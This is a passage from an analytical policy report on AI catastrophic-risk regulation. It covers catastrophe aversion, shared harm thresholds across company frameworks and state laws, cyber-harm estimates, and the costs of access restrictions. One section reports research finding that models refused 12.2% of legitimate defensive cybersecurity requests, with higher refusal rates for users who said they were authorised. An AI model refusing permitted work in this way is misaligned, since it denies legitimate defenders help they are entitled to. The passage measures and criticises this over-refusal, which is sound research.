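For deaths, only the expected share of the population killed matters in this model, so a 1% yearly chance of losing a tenth of the population counts the same as a 10% chance of losing a hundredth. With the same odds and shares for consumption, the rarer, larger loss is worse. Anyone who applied the model to AI would therefore give extra weight to the size of a cyber attack that ruined a tenth of the economy, but not to the size of a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population. The result for deaths follows from the assumption that social welfare is proportional to the number of people alive, which Martin and Pindyck call an important caveat. It isn't evidence that people are indifferent to the size of a death toll.

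### One large death toll or many small ones

*Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of possible death tolls when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Adding up individuals' expected utilities doesn't produce this preference, so a catastrophe-averse regulator has to give each additional death in the same event more weight than the one before.

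Suppose cyber attacks kill 1,000 people every year, while an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, so a regulator who counts every death equally would treat the harms as equal. If the regulator instead raises each death toll to the power of 1.2, a mild form of catastrophe aversion, the pandemic counts as about 2.5 times as bad. To make the harms equal, the biological threshold would have to apply when the yearly chance of the pandemic reached 0.4%. With a power of 2, which matches the Dutch nuclear limit described earlier, it would have to apply at 0.01%, when expected deaths were only 10 a year.

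The choice of power therefore matters a great deal, but little evidence supports any particular one. Hammitt and Treich report a review in which empirical studies supported catastrophe aversion less often than not. This casts doubt on HSE's view that society especially minds large accidents. Some people even prefer to share the danger. A family may choose to fly on one plane so that nobody would be left to grieve if it crashed, even though separate flights would make it less likely that they all die.

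Another possible explanation is that people care more about spreading risk fairly. Suppose the expected number of deaths in a town is one. If every resident faces the same small, independent risk, anywhere from zero people to the whole town could die. If two residents each face a 50% risk and the others face none, at most two people can die. Catastrophe aversion favours the second arrangement, even though it is unfair to the two residents who bear all the risk.

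That conflict disappears when everyone shares the same fate. In a town of 10,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance that everybody dies gives each resident the same risk as the certain death of one person chosen at random. A regulator can treat the chance of everybody dying as worse without asking anyone to bear more than an equal share of the risk.

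## A common harm level in AI proposals, company frameworks and state laws

Anyone deciding how much extra weight a large disaster deserves first needs a level of harm to apply that weight to. Koessler and colleagues suggest that cyber and CBRN could share a harm level. Company frameworks and state laws now contain several that apply across domains. But these levels specify how bad an event must be, not how likely it may be, so they don't equalise expected harm.

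### From equal risk to consistent spending

Koessler and colleagues expect a shared risk level to make the allocation of safety resources consistent. It does so by definition if "consistent" means that the same danger remains in every domain. But if the word means that another dollar buys the same amount of safety in every domain, a shared risk level achieves this only when k/e, the cost of a safeguard tier divided by the share of harm it removes, is also the same across domains.

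Suppose a biological tier costs $60 million a year and removes 60% of the harm, while a cyber tier costs $20 million and removes 20%. Cost divided by the fraction of harm removed (k/e) is $100 million for both. If both tiers start when expected harm reaches $200 million, each costs 50 cents per dollar of harm avoided, and the two rules agree. If the cyber tier costs $60 million instead, it costs $1.50 per dollar of harm avoided, and the rules conflict.

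There is no reason to expect k/e to be equal in practice. It depends on how well a filter recognises dangerous requests, how many legitimate users it obstructs and how easily attackers get around it. All three differ between questions about pathogens and questions about software flaws.

Koessler and colleagues worried about a different inconsistency. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may unknowingly accept much more danger in one domain than in another. A common risk level prevents this. They also note that a company could get the same benefit without a risk threshold, by estimating its risks and allocating resources consistently on that basis. This weakens the case for a common level in particular, because a company with those estimates could just as well combine them with costs and follow the equal-marginal-cost rule.

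### What counts as one risk

Whether two limits are "the same" also depends on how much each covers. Koessler and colleagues say that, other things equal, a limit on a narrower type of risk should be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the total. Their example is the old American launch rules, which set a separate limit for each hazard.

Suppose a regulator limits expected harm to $100 million a year in cyber and $100 million in CBRN. It then splits CBRN into biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and gives each its own $100 million limit. The harm it permits from these weapons has quadrupled, although the weapons haven't changed. It could instead limit each category to $25 million, but then cyber and biology would no longer have the same limit.

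A serious weakness of the equal-harm rule is that its answers depend on how people group the risks, and nobody has a principled way to decide whether "biology" or "CBRN" is the right counterpart to "cyber". The equal-marginal-cost rule mostly avoids this problem. If a developer should spend up to a dollar to avoid a dollar of harm, that limit applies to a measure against nerve gas however nerve gas is categorized.

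OpenAI's two frameworks group these weapons differently. The *Preparedness Framework* combines biological and chemical threats in one tracked category and leaves nuclear and radiological threats in a research category, which has no High or Critical threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, combines all four. But OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

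The period a limit covers can also make it stricter for one domain than another. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit a company's business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a model helps three groups start weapons projects and each project takes three years, a 12-month estimate of the harm is zero. The same estimate would include most of the damage from a model that helps with ransomware, so a single 12-month limit would be much laxer for biology.

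### How firmly they propose it

Koessler and colleagues allow many reasons to depart from a common level. Greater benefits or higher mitigation costs can justify a less strict threshold. A company might even keep a capability threshold after finding that it permits too much risk, because the capability is very useful or the risk estimate looks unreliable.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions for now but not determine them, because current risk estimates are too weak. There are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in society's defences. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests.

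So they are firm that companies should compare risks in common units and fairly relaxed about whether the limits should match.

### What the frameworks and laws specify

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

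OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the same definition of severe harm in every domain, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be harm that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021.

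The High thresholds correspond to quite different dangers. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI associates High with more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks. In cyber, it expects more of the attacks that already happen. In self-improvement, High is a milestone by which OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security. OpenAI doesn't give a number for any of the three. At the Critical level in biology, it mentions millions of deaths, roughly a thousand times the minimum for severe harm.

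The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower minimum. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of property damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the minimum is at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for damage.

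Yet the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are almost identical in the two documents. OpenAI describes Tier 2 with the same test as High, and Tier 3 with the same test as Critical. If the definition of harm had determined the thresholds, a minimum 40 times lower should have made them stricter. OpenAI appears to have chosen the capability thresholds on other grounds and attached two definitions of harm to them.

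In its newer framework, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN, cyber and loss of control, and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the framework's section on accepting risk doesn't set an acceptable probability or include a test of what a safeguard costs. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it also treats the model as having crossed it. This precaution is sensible, but it makes thresholds stricter where the capability tests are worse, and those may not be the areas where harm is greatest or protection costs least.

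The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53. The act counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and applies the same figures to weapons, to crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and to models that evade control. New York's legislature chose 100 deaths or serious injuries when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and decide what is acceptable.

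Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the wording of the equal-harm rule. The September 2025 version uses the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. Expected harm takes probability into account, and "additional" limits it to marginal harm. But the framework doesn't put a number on "severe scale", so outsiders can't check whether the thresholds are set at the same level of expected harm. For automated AI research, it uses the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm.

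| Text | Severity | Probability | Same in every domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No acceptable figure | Severity only |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Estimated in three domains, no acceptable figure | Severity only |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | "Severe scale" | Part of "expected harm", no figure | Not for AI research |
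| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" risk | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" | Yes |

None of these texts puts a figure on how much a developer should spend to remove a unit of risk.

OpenAI's definitions may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* on 18 August 2026. A replacement does not seem to have appeared by mid-November, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows OpenAI still using the High and Critical levels on 5 November. On 18 November, OpenAI described new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review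 before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. These measures change how OpenAI gathers evidence, but they don't set a common level of expected harm.

### Why a severity floor doesn't equalise harm

A floor of 50 deaths determines which events count, but events on the same side of it can differ enormously in expected harm, as these invented risks show.

| Risk | Frequency | Deaths each time | Expected deaths a year | Above the floor? |
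|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital network | Once in 10 years | 60 | 6 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | Once in 1,000 years | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Small attacks on clinics | Ten a year | 40 | 400 | No |

The pandemic and the hospital attack both qualify, though the pandemic causes 167 times as many expected deaths. The small attacks don't qualify, because no single incident kills more than 50 people. Together they still cause 67 times as many expected deaths as the hospital attack.

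Adding the same probability limit for every domain to a common harm level wouldn't be enough to equalize expected harm. Suppose a regulator allows each domain a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an incident that kills more than 50 people. If such incidents kill an average of 100 people in cyber and a million in biology, the regulator has allowed 0.1 expected deaths a year in cyber and 1,000 in biology.

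Regulators in other industries often avoid this problem by setting several limits, with a lower permitted probability for each larger death toll. If the permitted probability falls tenfold whenever the death toll rises tenfold, the limit could be 1 in 1,000 a year for an incident that kills 100 people and 1 in 10 million a year for one that kills a million. At those limits, each incident causes 0.1 expected deaths a year. A domain with many possible incidents would still need a limit on their total expected deaths.

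A floor that can be met by either deaths or dollars also implies a dollar value for a life. California's figures treat 50 deaths and $1 billion as equally serious, which implies $20 million per death. At the $11 million that Kniesner and Viscusi use, 51 deaths meet the floor with $561 million of harm, while an attack that destroys $900 million of property does more harm but falls below it. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property also falls below the floor, because neither figure is large enough alone.

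The gap is probably wider in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If "thousands" means 5,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" means $500 billion, the implied price is $100 million per death. A floor like this is stricter for biological weapons, which mainly threaten lives, than for cyber attacks, which mostly cost money. The difference could be defended on the grounds that economic losses are easier to recover from, but then those who set the floor should state that reason and give it an explicit weight that people can dispute.

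A floor can't serve as a risk threshold, but it can still be useful. Legislators need to decide which dangers a law covers, and a simple number stops companies from filling their reports with minor harms.

### Twelve company frameworks

Missing probabilities are a problem across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 company-criterion pairs.

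Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies could improve a great deal by adopting their peers' practices, since a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Copying each other's best practices would help companies less with risk levels. In the area that includes setting a risk tolerance, a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would score only 39%, the lowest of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

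Stelling and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. They want companies to translate it into pairs of thresholds. When a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach another, and the company should use a risk model to show why this keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. Their approach therefore limits the harm that remains once the tier is in place. A company could set one tolerance for all domains, since probability and severity apply equally well to a pandemic and a power cut, or a separate tolerance for each.

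They argue that a company with no stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that level or notice when it rises. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

They call the safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and say that companies mostly describe research still to be done. This also matters for the equal-marginal-cost rule, because a developer can't estimate k/e for a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

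The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge its quality, and they accept that scoring involves subjective judgment. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which would still fall short on tolerance because it doesn't include an acceptable probability.

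### Incentives to misstate harm and cost

Under either rule, a company has a reason to understate risk. If it reports half the true expected harm, it can wait to add safeguards until the true expected harm is twice the level at which the rule requires them. Koessler and colleagues worry that the uncertainty in these estimates lets a company reach the answer it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility".

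They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, from outside the company and with more varied backgrounds. A company could also divide a risk into steps and give each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another with acquiring the material, and others with producing, formulating and releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one step doesn't know what answer would keep the total under the limit.

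Dividing the work makes deliberate manipulation harder, but it can make a shared bias worse. If five assessors each underestimate the probability of their step by 30%, the combined estimate is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the true value. Some of the assessors therefore need to be independent of the company, and a regulator may have to make its own estimate.

Under the equal-marginal-cost rule, a tier starts when H reaches k/(λe). A company can therefore delay it by understating harm, overstating the cost k or understating the safeguard's effectiveness e, which is the share of harm it removes. If the company reports half the true harm, 1.5 times the true cost and two-thirds of the true effectiveness, the tier starts when the true harm is 4.5 times as high as it should be. Under the equal-harm rule, with a trigger based on harm before the new safeguards, only the understated harm matters and the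 factor is 2.

A company can also have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate how well its safeguards work, if a regulator limits the harm that remains with the tier in place. A regulator could counter both incentives by using the same estimate of e to decide whether the tier is required and whether the remaining harm is acceptable. A company that claimed its filter was useless to avoid installing it would then have trouble showing that its model was safe to release.

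Exaggerated costs are easier to catch than understated harm, at least after the fact. A company that has installed a monitoring system knows how much computing power it uses, and an auditor can check the records. Constantin reports an estimate of this kind, roughly 20%, for OpenAI's monitoring. Stelling and colleagues also observe that when one company adopts a measure, it becomes harder for the others to claim that the measure is impractical. Lost benefits and the cost of delay are much harder to verify, and they may make up most of the total cost of the strictest safeguards.

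HSE's test of gross disproportion is a cruder remedy. If companies must install any safeguard that costs less than three times its benefit, one that triples its cost estimates only cancels out the test's bias towards safety. But an honest company has to buy safeguards worth as little as a third of their cost.

A regulator can also avoid asking about costs, as with Baumol and Oates's pollution tax or the single limit on launch risk. Koessler and colleagues add that a company free to choose its own safeguards has a reason to invent cheaper ones. An AI developer with a single limit on total expected harm would have no reason to exaggerate its costs to the regulator. But it would have an even stronger reason to understate harm, because a lower estimate in one domain would leave more of the limit for others.

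Current law may also discourage companies from stating any number. Under California's act, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could more easily test a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Requiring every large developer by law to state a probability would remove the advantage of being vague.

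Someone would then have to check the numbers, and few companies have an internal system for that. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. OpenAI says that an internal advisory group may review its decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions.

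## Cyber: expected damage and the cost of restricting access

No company framework quantifies the cyber harm the company would accept, so Anterola and colleagues try to estimate it in dollars from the companies' thresholds. They want all developers to have the same minimum thresholds. They complete the calculation for only one of the three domains, cyber.

### How the model works

The cyber model divides cybercrime into ten pathways, such as phishing, ransomware against small firms and attacks on critical infrastructure. The harm that AI adds is the marginal risk defined earlier, calculated for each pathway j from attempts a year (N), probability of success (P) and harm per success (h), and then summed:

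ΔH = Σⱼ (Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ with AI − Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ without AI)

The last step multiplies each pathway's added harm by an exposure factor, which depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and 2 if anyone can download the weights, because users can then copy and alter the model. It is less than 1 if access is more restricted.

Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there would be 80 million phishing attempts a year, of which 10% would succeed at an average cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In that case, they assume 20% more attempts, with 12% of the extra ones succeeding, which adds 1.92 million successes and $19.2 billion in harm.

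| Type of attacker | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled, many victims | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Organised fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Highly skilled attackers, including states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

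Almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from the common crimes in the first two rows. The model counts only additional attempts and assumes that existing criminals get no better. If all attempts in the first three rows succeeded at the higher rates, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

Estimates of the damage from cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 of these estimates and made their own by adding about $200 billion lost by businesses, $200 billion lost by individuals and $100 billion spent on defence. Their 90% confidence interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

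The estimate for businesses starts from a British government survey that implies an average loss of $726 per firm from its worst incident of the year. Multiplying this by three to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million firms, by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to scale from Britain to the world gives the global estimate. The factor of three is the estimators' own judgement.

To estimate individuals' losses, they used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans, who had lost an average of $49 to six kinds of crime. They assumed these six make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but also report a figure of 14% for 2024. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $450 billion and the overall total to about $750 billion, which is still within their range.

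Counting defence spending as harm causes a problem for both rules. If a firm buys better protection, measured harm goes up even if no attack has occurred. An analyst who wants to compare the cost of safety with the harm it prevents would have to count this $100 billion as a cost instead.

The split among pathways is less well supported than the total. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten figures to add up to $500 billion, and a rough check suggests that the ransomware figures are too high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), an earlier paper by Barrett and colleagues, assumes an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack on a small or medium-sized firm. It cites an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024, which at that average would mean about 4,900 successful attacks. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of 125,000. Some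 payments surely go unrecorded, but there would have to be many of them to explain a 25-fold difference.

### How much the answer depends on the guesses

Anterola and colleagues recalculate the added harm for each kind of access, using the low, central and high estimates of current cybercrime. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Who can use the model | Cybercrime now 100 | Cybercrime now 500 | Cybercrime now 1,000 |
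|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| The public | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The public, with misuse filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Verified users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's SB 53. At the central estimate, safeguards must cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring (1 divided by 67.9) to keep expected damage below that threshold. The figure is 7.4% at the low estimate and 0.74% at the high estimate.

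Anterola and colleagues guessed the exposure factors and the increases in attempts and success rates, so they make a firm claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion even at the low estimate. The central estimate would have to overstate that harm by a factor of 68 to reverse this result. Their result for verified users is much more fragile, since it would change if the harm were about three times the central figure.

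They also leave out AI's help to defenders, which they think is greatest against common crimes. The total would fall to $30.7 billion if that help cancelled 75% of the added harm in the first two rows of the earlier table, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of that harm.

Public access easily exceeds the $1 billion limit because existing cybercrime causes far more damage than that. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that an increase of only 0.2% would exceed the limit. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, a forum post, points out that by this logic a government might have to ban ordinary software improvements, since criminals use software too. This is a good objection to any rule that counts only harm. A new database that made criminals 0.2% more productive would exceed the limit, however much it helped everyone else.

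### Many small crimes or one large attack

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while $67.9 billion is a yearly total across millions of crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion as a rough reference. The European Union's Code of Practice may also be relevant, since Lukosiute and colleagues think it could cover an accumulation of smaller attacks.

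The same model release is 68 times over the limit if harm is added up over a year, but only occasionally causes a single incident that reaches the $1 billion needed to count under California's law. In Anterola and colleagues' model, only two pathways have an average cost above $1 billion per successful attack: disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on the systems of a whole country. AI adds about $10 million a year to the expected damage from these two, or one more successful attack every 380 years. It also adds about one supply-chain attack every three years, at an average cost of $500 million, and some of those might exceed $1 billion.

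The low figure for the largest attacks is an assumption, and other researchers give reasons to doubt it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both were worms that spread from computer to computer and destroyed data. Such worms depend on rare and powerful exploits, which few people can develop.

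Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records to suppose that an AI model with downloadable weights and no safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop these exploits. The median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median forecaster put it at 15%. Each figure was at least three times that group's estimate without the new ability.

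Halstead and Righetti's risk model implies that this ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm. Even the lower figure is about 50 times the estimate from Anterola and colleagues' model for its two most destructive pathways with downloadable weights. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and Halstead and Righetti regard the results as guides to the order of magnitude. But the gap matters to anyone who gives extra weight to large disasters, because Halstead and Righetti's estimate comes entirely from a rare event, while Anterola and colleagues' comes mostly from common crimes.

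Past incidents are of little help in assessing still larger attacks. According to a report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, causing some 10,000 times more disruption than the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### A trigger that doesn't use the dollar estimate

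Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes a particular simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built the simulation. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

They chose this point because models had gone from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it, which they consider a real change in ability. They say the trigger would still apply if the harm estimates were revised. They also propose higher thresholds for models that find unknown software flaws by themselves and for models that can break into well-defended systems.

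AISI's counts support the trigger, though Anterola and colleagues combine results from different dates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported successes in 6 of 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

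Anterola and colleagues use the earlier count for GPT-5.5, which is 2, and the later count for the other model, which is 6. Using 3 instead of 2 raises their estimate of the harm from GPT-5.5 from $55.9 billion to $58.9 billion. Both models reach the trigger with any of these counts.

A single lucky run can set off the trigger, although Anterola and colleagues meant their statistical test to prevent this. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, one completion is enough, however many other runs fail. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of reaching the trigger in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. They do want testers to fix the number of runs and the computing budget in advance, which at least treats all developers alike.

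The simulated network also had no active defenders, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The dollar model nevertheless uses the completion rate as the success rate for attacks on large firms. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the chances of success at each stage of such an attack and get 8.4% instead of 60%. They don't resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

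The total falls so little because the simulated attack doesn't measure how much a model helps with common crimes. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, a model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm. This is probably too high for a weak model, because they assume that such a model helps ordinary criminals as much as Mythos Preview does. Still, a developer that waits for the first completed attack could find that most of the expected harm had arrived earlier. This trigger marks a clear change in ability, but it doesn't meet the equal-harm rule's requirement to keep expected harm at a chosen level.

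### What the safeguards cost

Defenders often need the same information as attackers, so a model that refuses to help with attacks will also refuse some defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them.

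The models refused most often where help might matter most, rejecting 43.8% of requests about securing systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused none about reading system logs. Students who said they were authorised to do the work were refused more often than the others (21.8% compared with 11.6%).

The strictest model in the study refused 19.5% of the requests, and the most permissive refused 6.6%. The study used models from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but the difference between the models still shows how many more requests a stricter policy might refuse.

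Estimating the cost of refusals takes more than a refusal rate. Suppose 100,000 defenders each make ten requests on each of 250 working days, and each refusal wastes ten minutes of work worth $60 an hour. At a refusal rate of 12.2%, the lost time costs $305 million a year. If one refusal in 10,000 also leads to a successful attack that does $100,000 of damage, the total doubles to $610 million. Only the refusal rate in this example comes from evidence.

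Developers can block less legitimate work by choosing more carefully what to refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each kind of request by how much it would help an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how much the request would help defenders, how often legitimate users make it and how technically complex it is. This resembles applying the equal-marginal-cost rule to single requests, since a developer would first refuse the requests where doing so prevents the most harm for the least lost work.

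OpenAI also gives users more help with cyber tasks after they verify who they are. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels: standard GPT-5.5 for general use, a less restricted version for most defensive work, and a specialised model for authorised tests of live systems. In an example from *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, the standard model withholds an exploit for a known flaw but offers to help detect and repair it, so the defender loses only part of the help.

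Verification also burdens legitimate users. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. These requirements are a minor expense for a security company but might deter a volunteer who maintains free software. OpenAI doesn't say how many legitimate users give up or fail the checks.

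People who lose all access to advanced models lose other benefits as well as help with defense. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, argues that firms in a country cut off from these models would be less able to defend themselves and would also become less productive than foreign competitors.

### What a delay buys

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Axios reported that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Defenders kept some of it because GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards.

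Sixteen days is short compared with the time people take to install patches. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of common software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. They expect better AI to increase the risk of worms during this period, because it speeds up finding flaws more than patching them. Defenders might start to gain after 6 to 12 months, as software that AI has checked replaces older versions.

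Their survey comes closest to measuring how much harm safeguards prevent. It asked about two alternatives to releasing the weights without safeguards: keeping the model on the developer's servers with protections against misuse, or giving vetted defenders a four-month head start. The median respondent in each group expected both to reduce the risk from worms, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted four months would be long enough. Respondents also thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. These are forecasts about one kind of attack, and nobody has measured the effect in practice.

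The extra computing and delays for Astra are known only roughly, and OpenAI hasn't estimated the value of the legitimate security work its restrictions prevent.

### Applying the two rules

If Anterola and colleagues' central figures are right, an equal-harm limit of $1 billion a year would let a developer offer a model like Mythos Preview only to verified users. Anterola and colleagues have no estimate of biological harm, so they can't check whether a biological threshold set at the same limit would be stricter or laxer than the existing ones.

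The key figure for the equal-marginal-cost rule is how much harm each additional restriction prevents. Subtracting neighbouring rows in the table of access conditions gives these amounts, in billions of dollars a year.

| Additional restriction | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add misuse filters to public access | 5.7 | 28.6 | 57.1 |
| Admit only verified users | 7.8 | 39.0 | 78.1 |
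| Shut out verified users too | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If society will pay up to a dollar to avoid a dollar of harm, these are also the highest yearly costs at which each restriction is worthwhile. The first two restrictions could be expensive and still be worthwhile. Shutting out verified users would prevent about $0.3 billion of harm. The world spends about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, so verified access would be worth more than $0.3 billion if it made this spending 0.2% more effective.

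The two rules could therefore conflict. Under a limit of $100 million a year, the equal-harm rule would require the developer to end verified defenders' access, while the equal-marginal-cost rule would probably let them keep it. This conclusion depends on the guess that verification excludes nearly all attackers, and on a model that gives little weight to the largest attacks.

Restrictions can also increase harm by weakening defence. At the central estimate, limiting access to verified users prevents $39 billion of AI-enabled harm, equal to 7.8% of the harm from existing cybercrime. If the same restriction weakened defenders enough to raise existing cybercrime by 7.8%, the net reduction in harm would be zero. For misuse filters, the break-even increase is 5.7%. These percentages are the same at the low and high estimates because all the harm figures change in proportion.

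A single developer may also prevent much less harm than the table suggests. If two equally capable models are publicly available and one developer withdraws its model, attackers can switch to the other. The first developer bears the burden of restricting access, but most of the benefit appears only when the second developer restricts access too. Common minimum thresholds are meant to solve this problem.

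The cost of avoiding one more dollar of cyber harm is still unknown. To calculate it, a developer would need to know the value of the legitimate work that a restriction prevents and how much harm it avoids. A developer can't get the second figure from crime statistics, because even $39 billion is small compared with the uncertainty in the total. Anterola and colleagues propose that auditors measure how often identity checks admit the wrong people and how often criminals take over verified accounts, but no existing body can require developers across the industry to allow such audits. To estimate the value of legitimate work, OpenAI could compare how quickly organisations fix flaws after gaining trusted access with how quickly similar organisations fix them while waiting for it.

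## Biological weapons: expected deaths and the cost of safeguards

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so analysts have to estimate expected deaths by judging who might try and how far they would get, whereas estimates of cyber harm can start from real losses. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes such an estimate for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

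### From a trial result to expected deaths

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

- the people with the education and money to try
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
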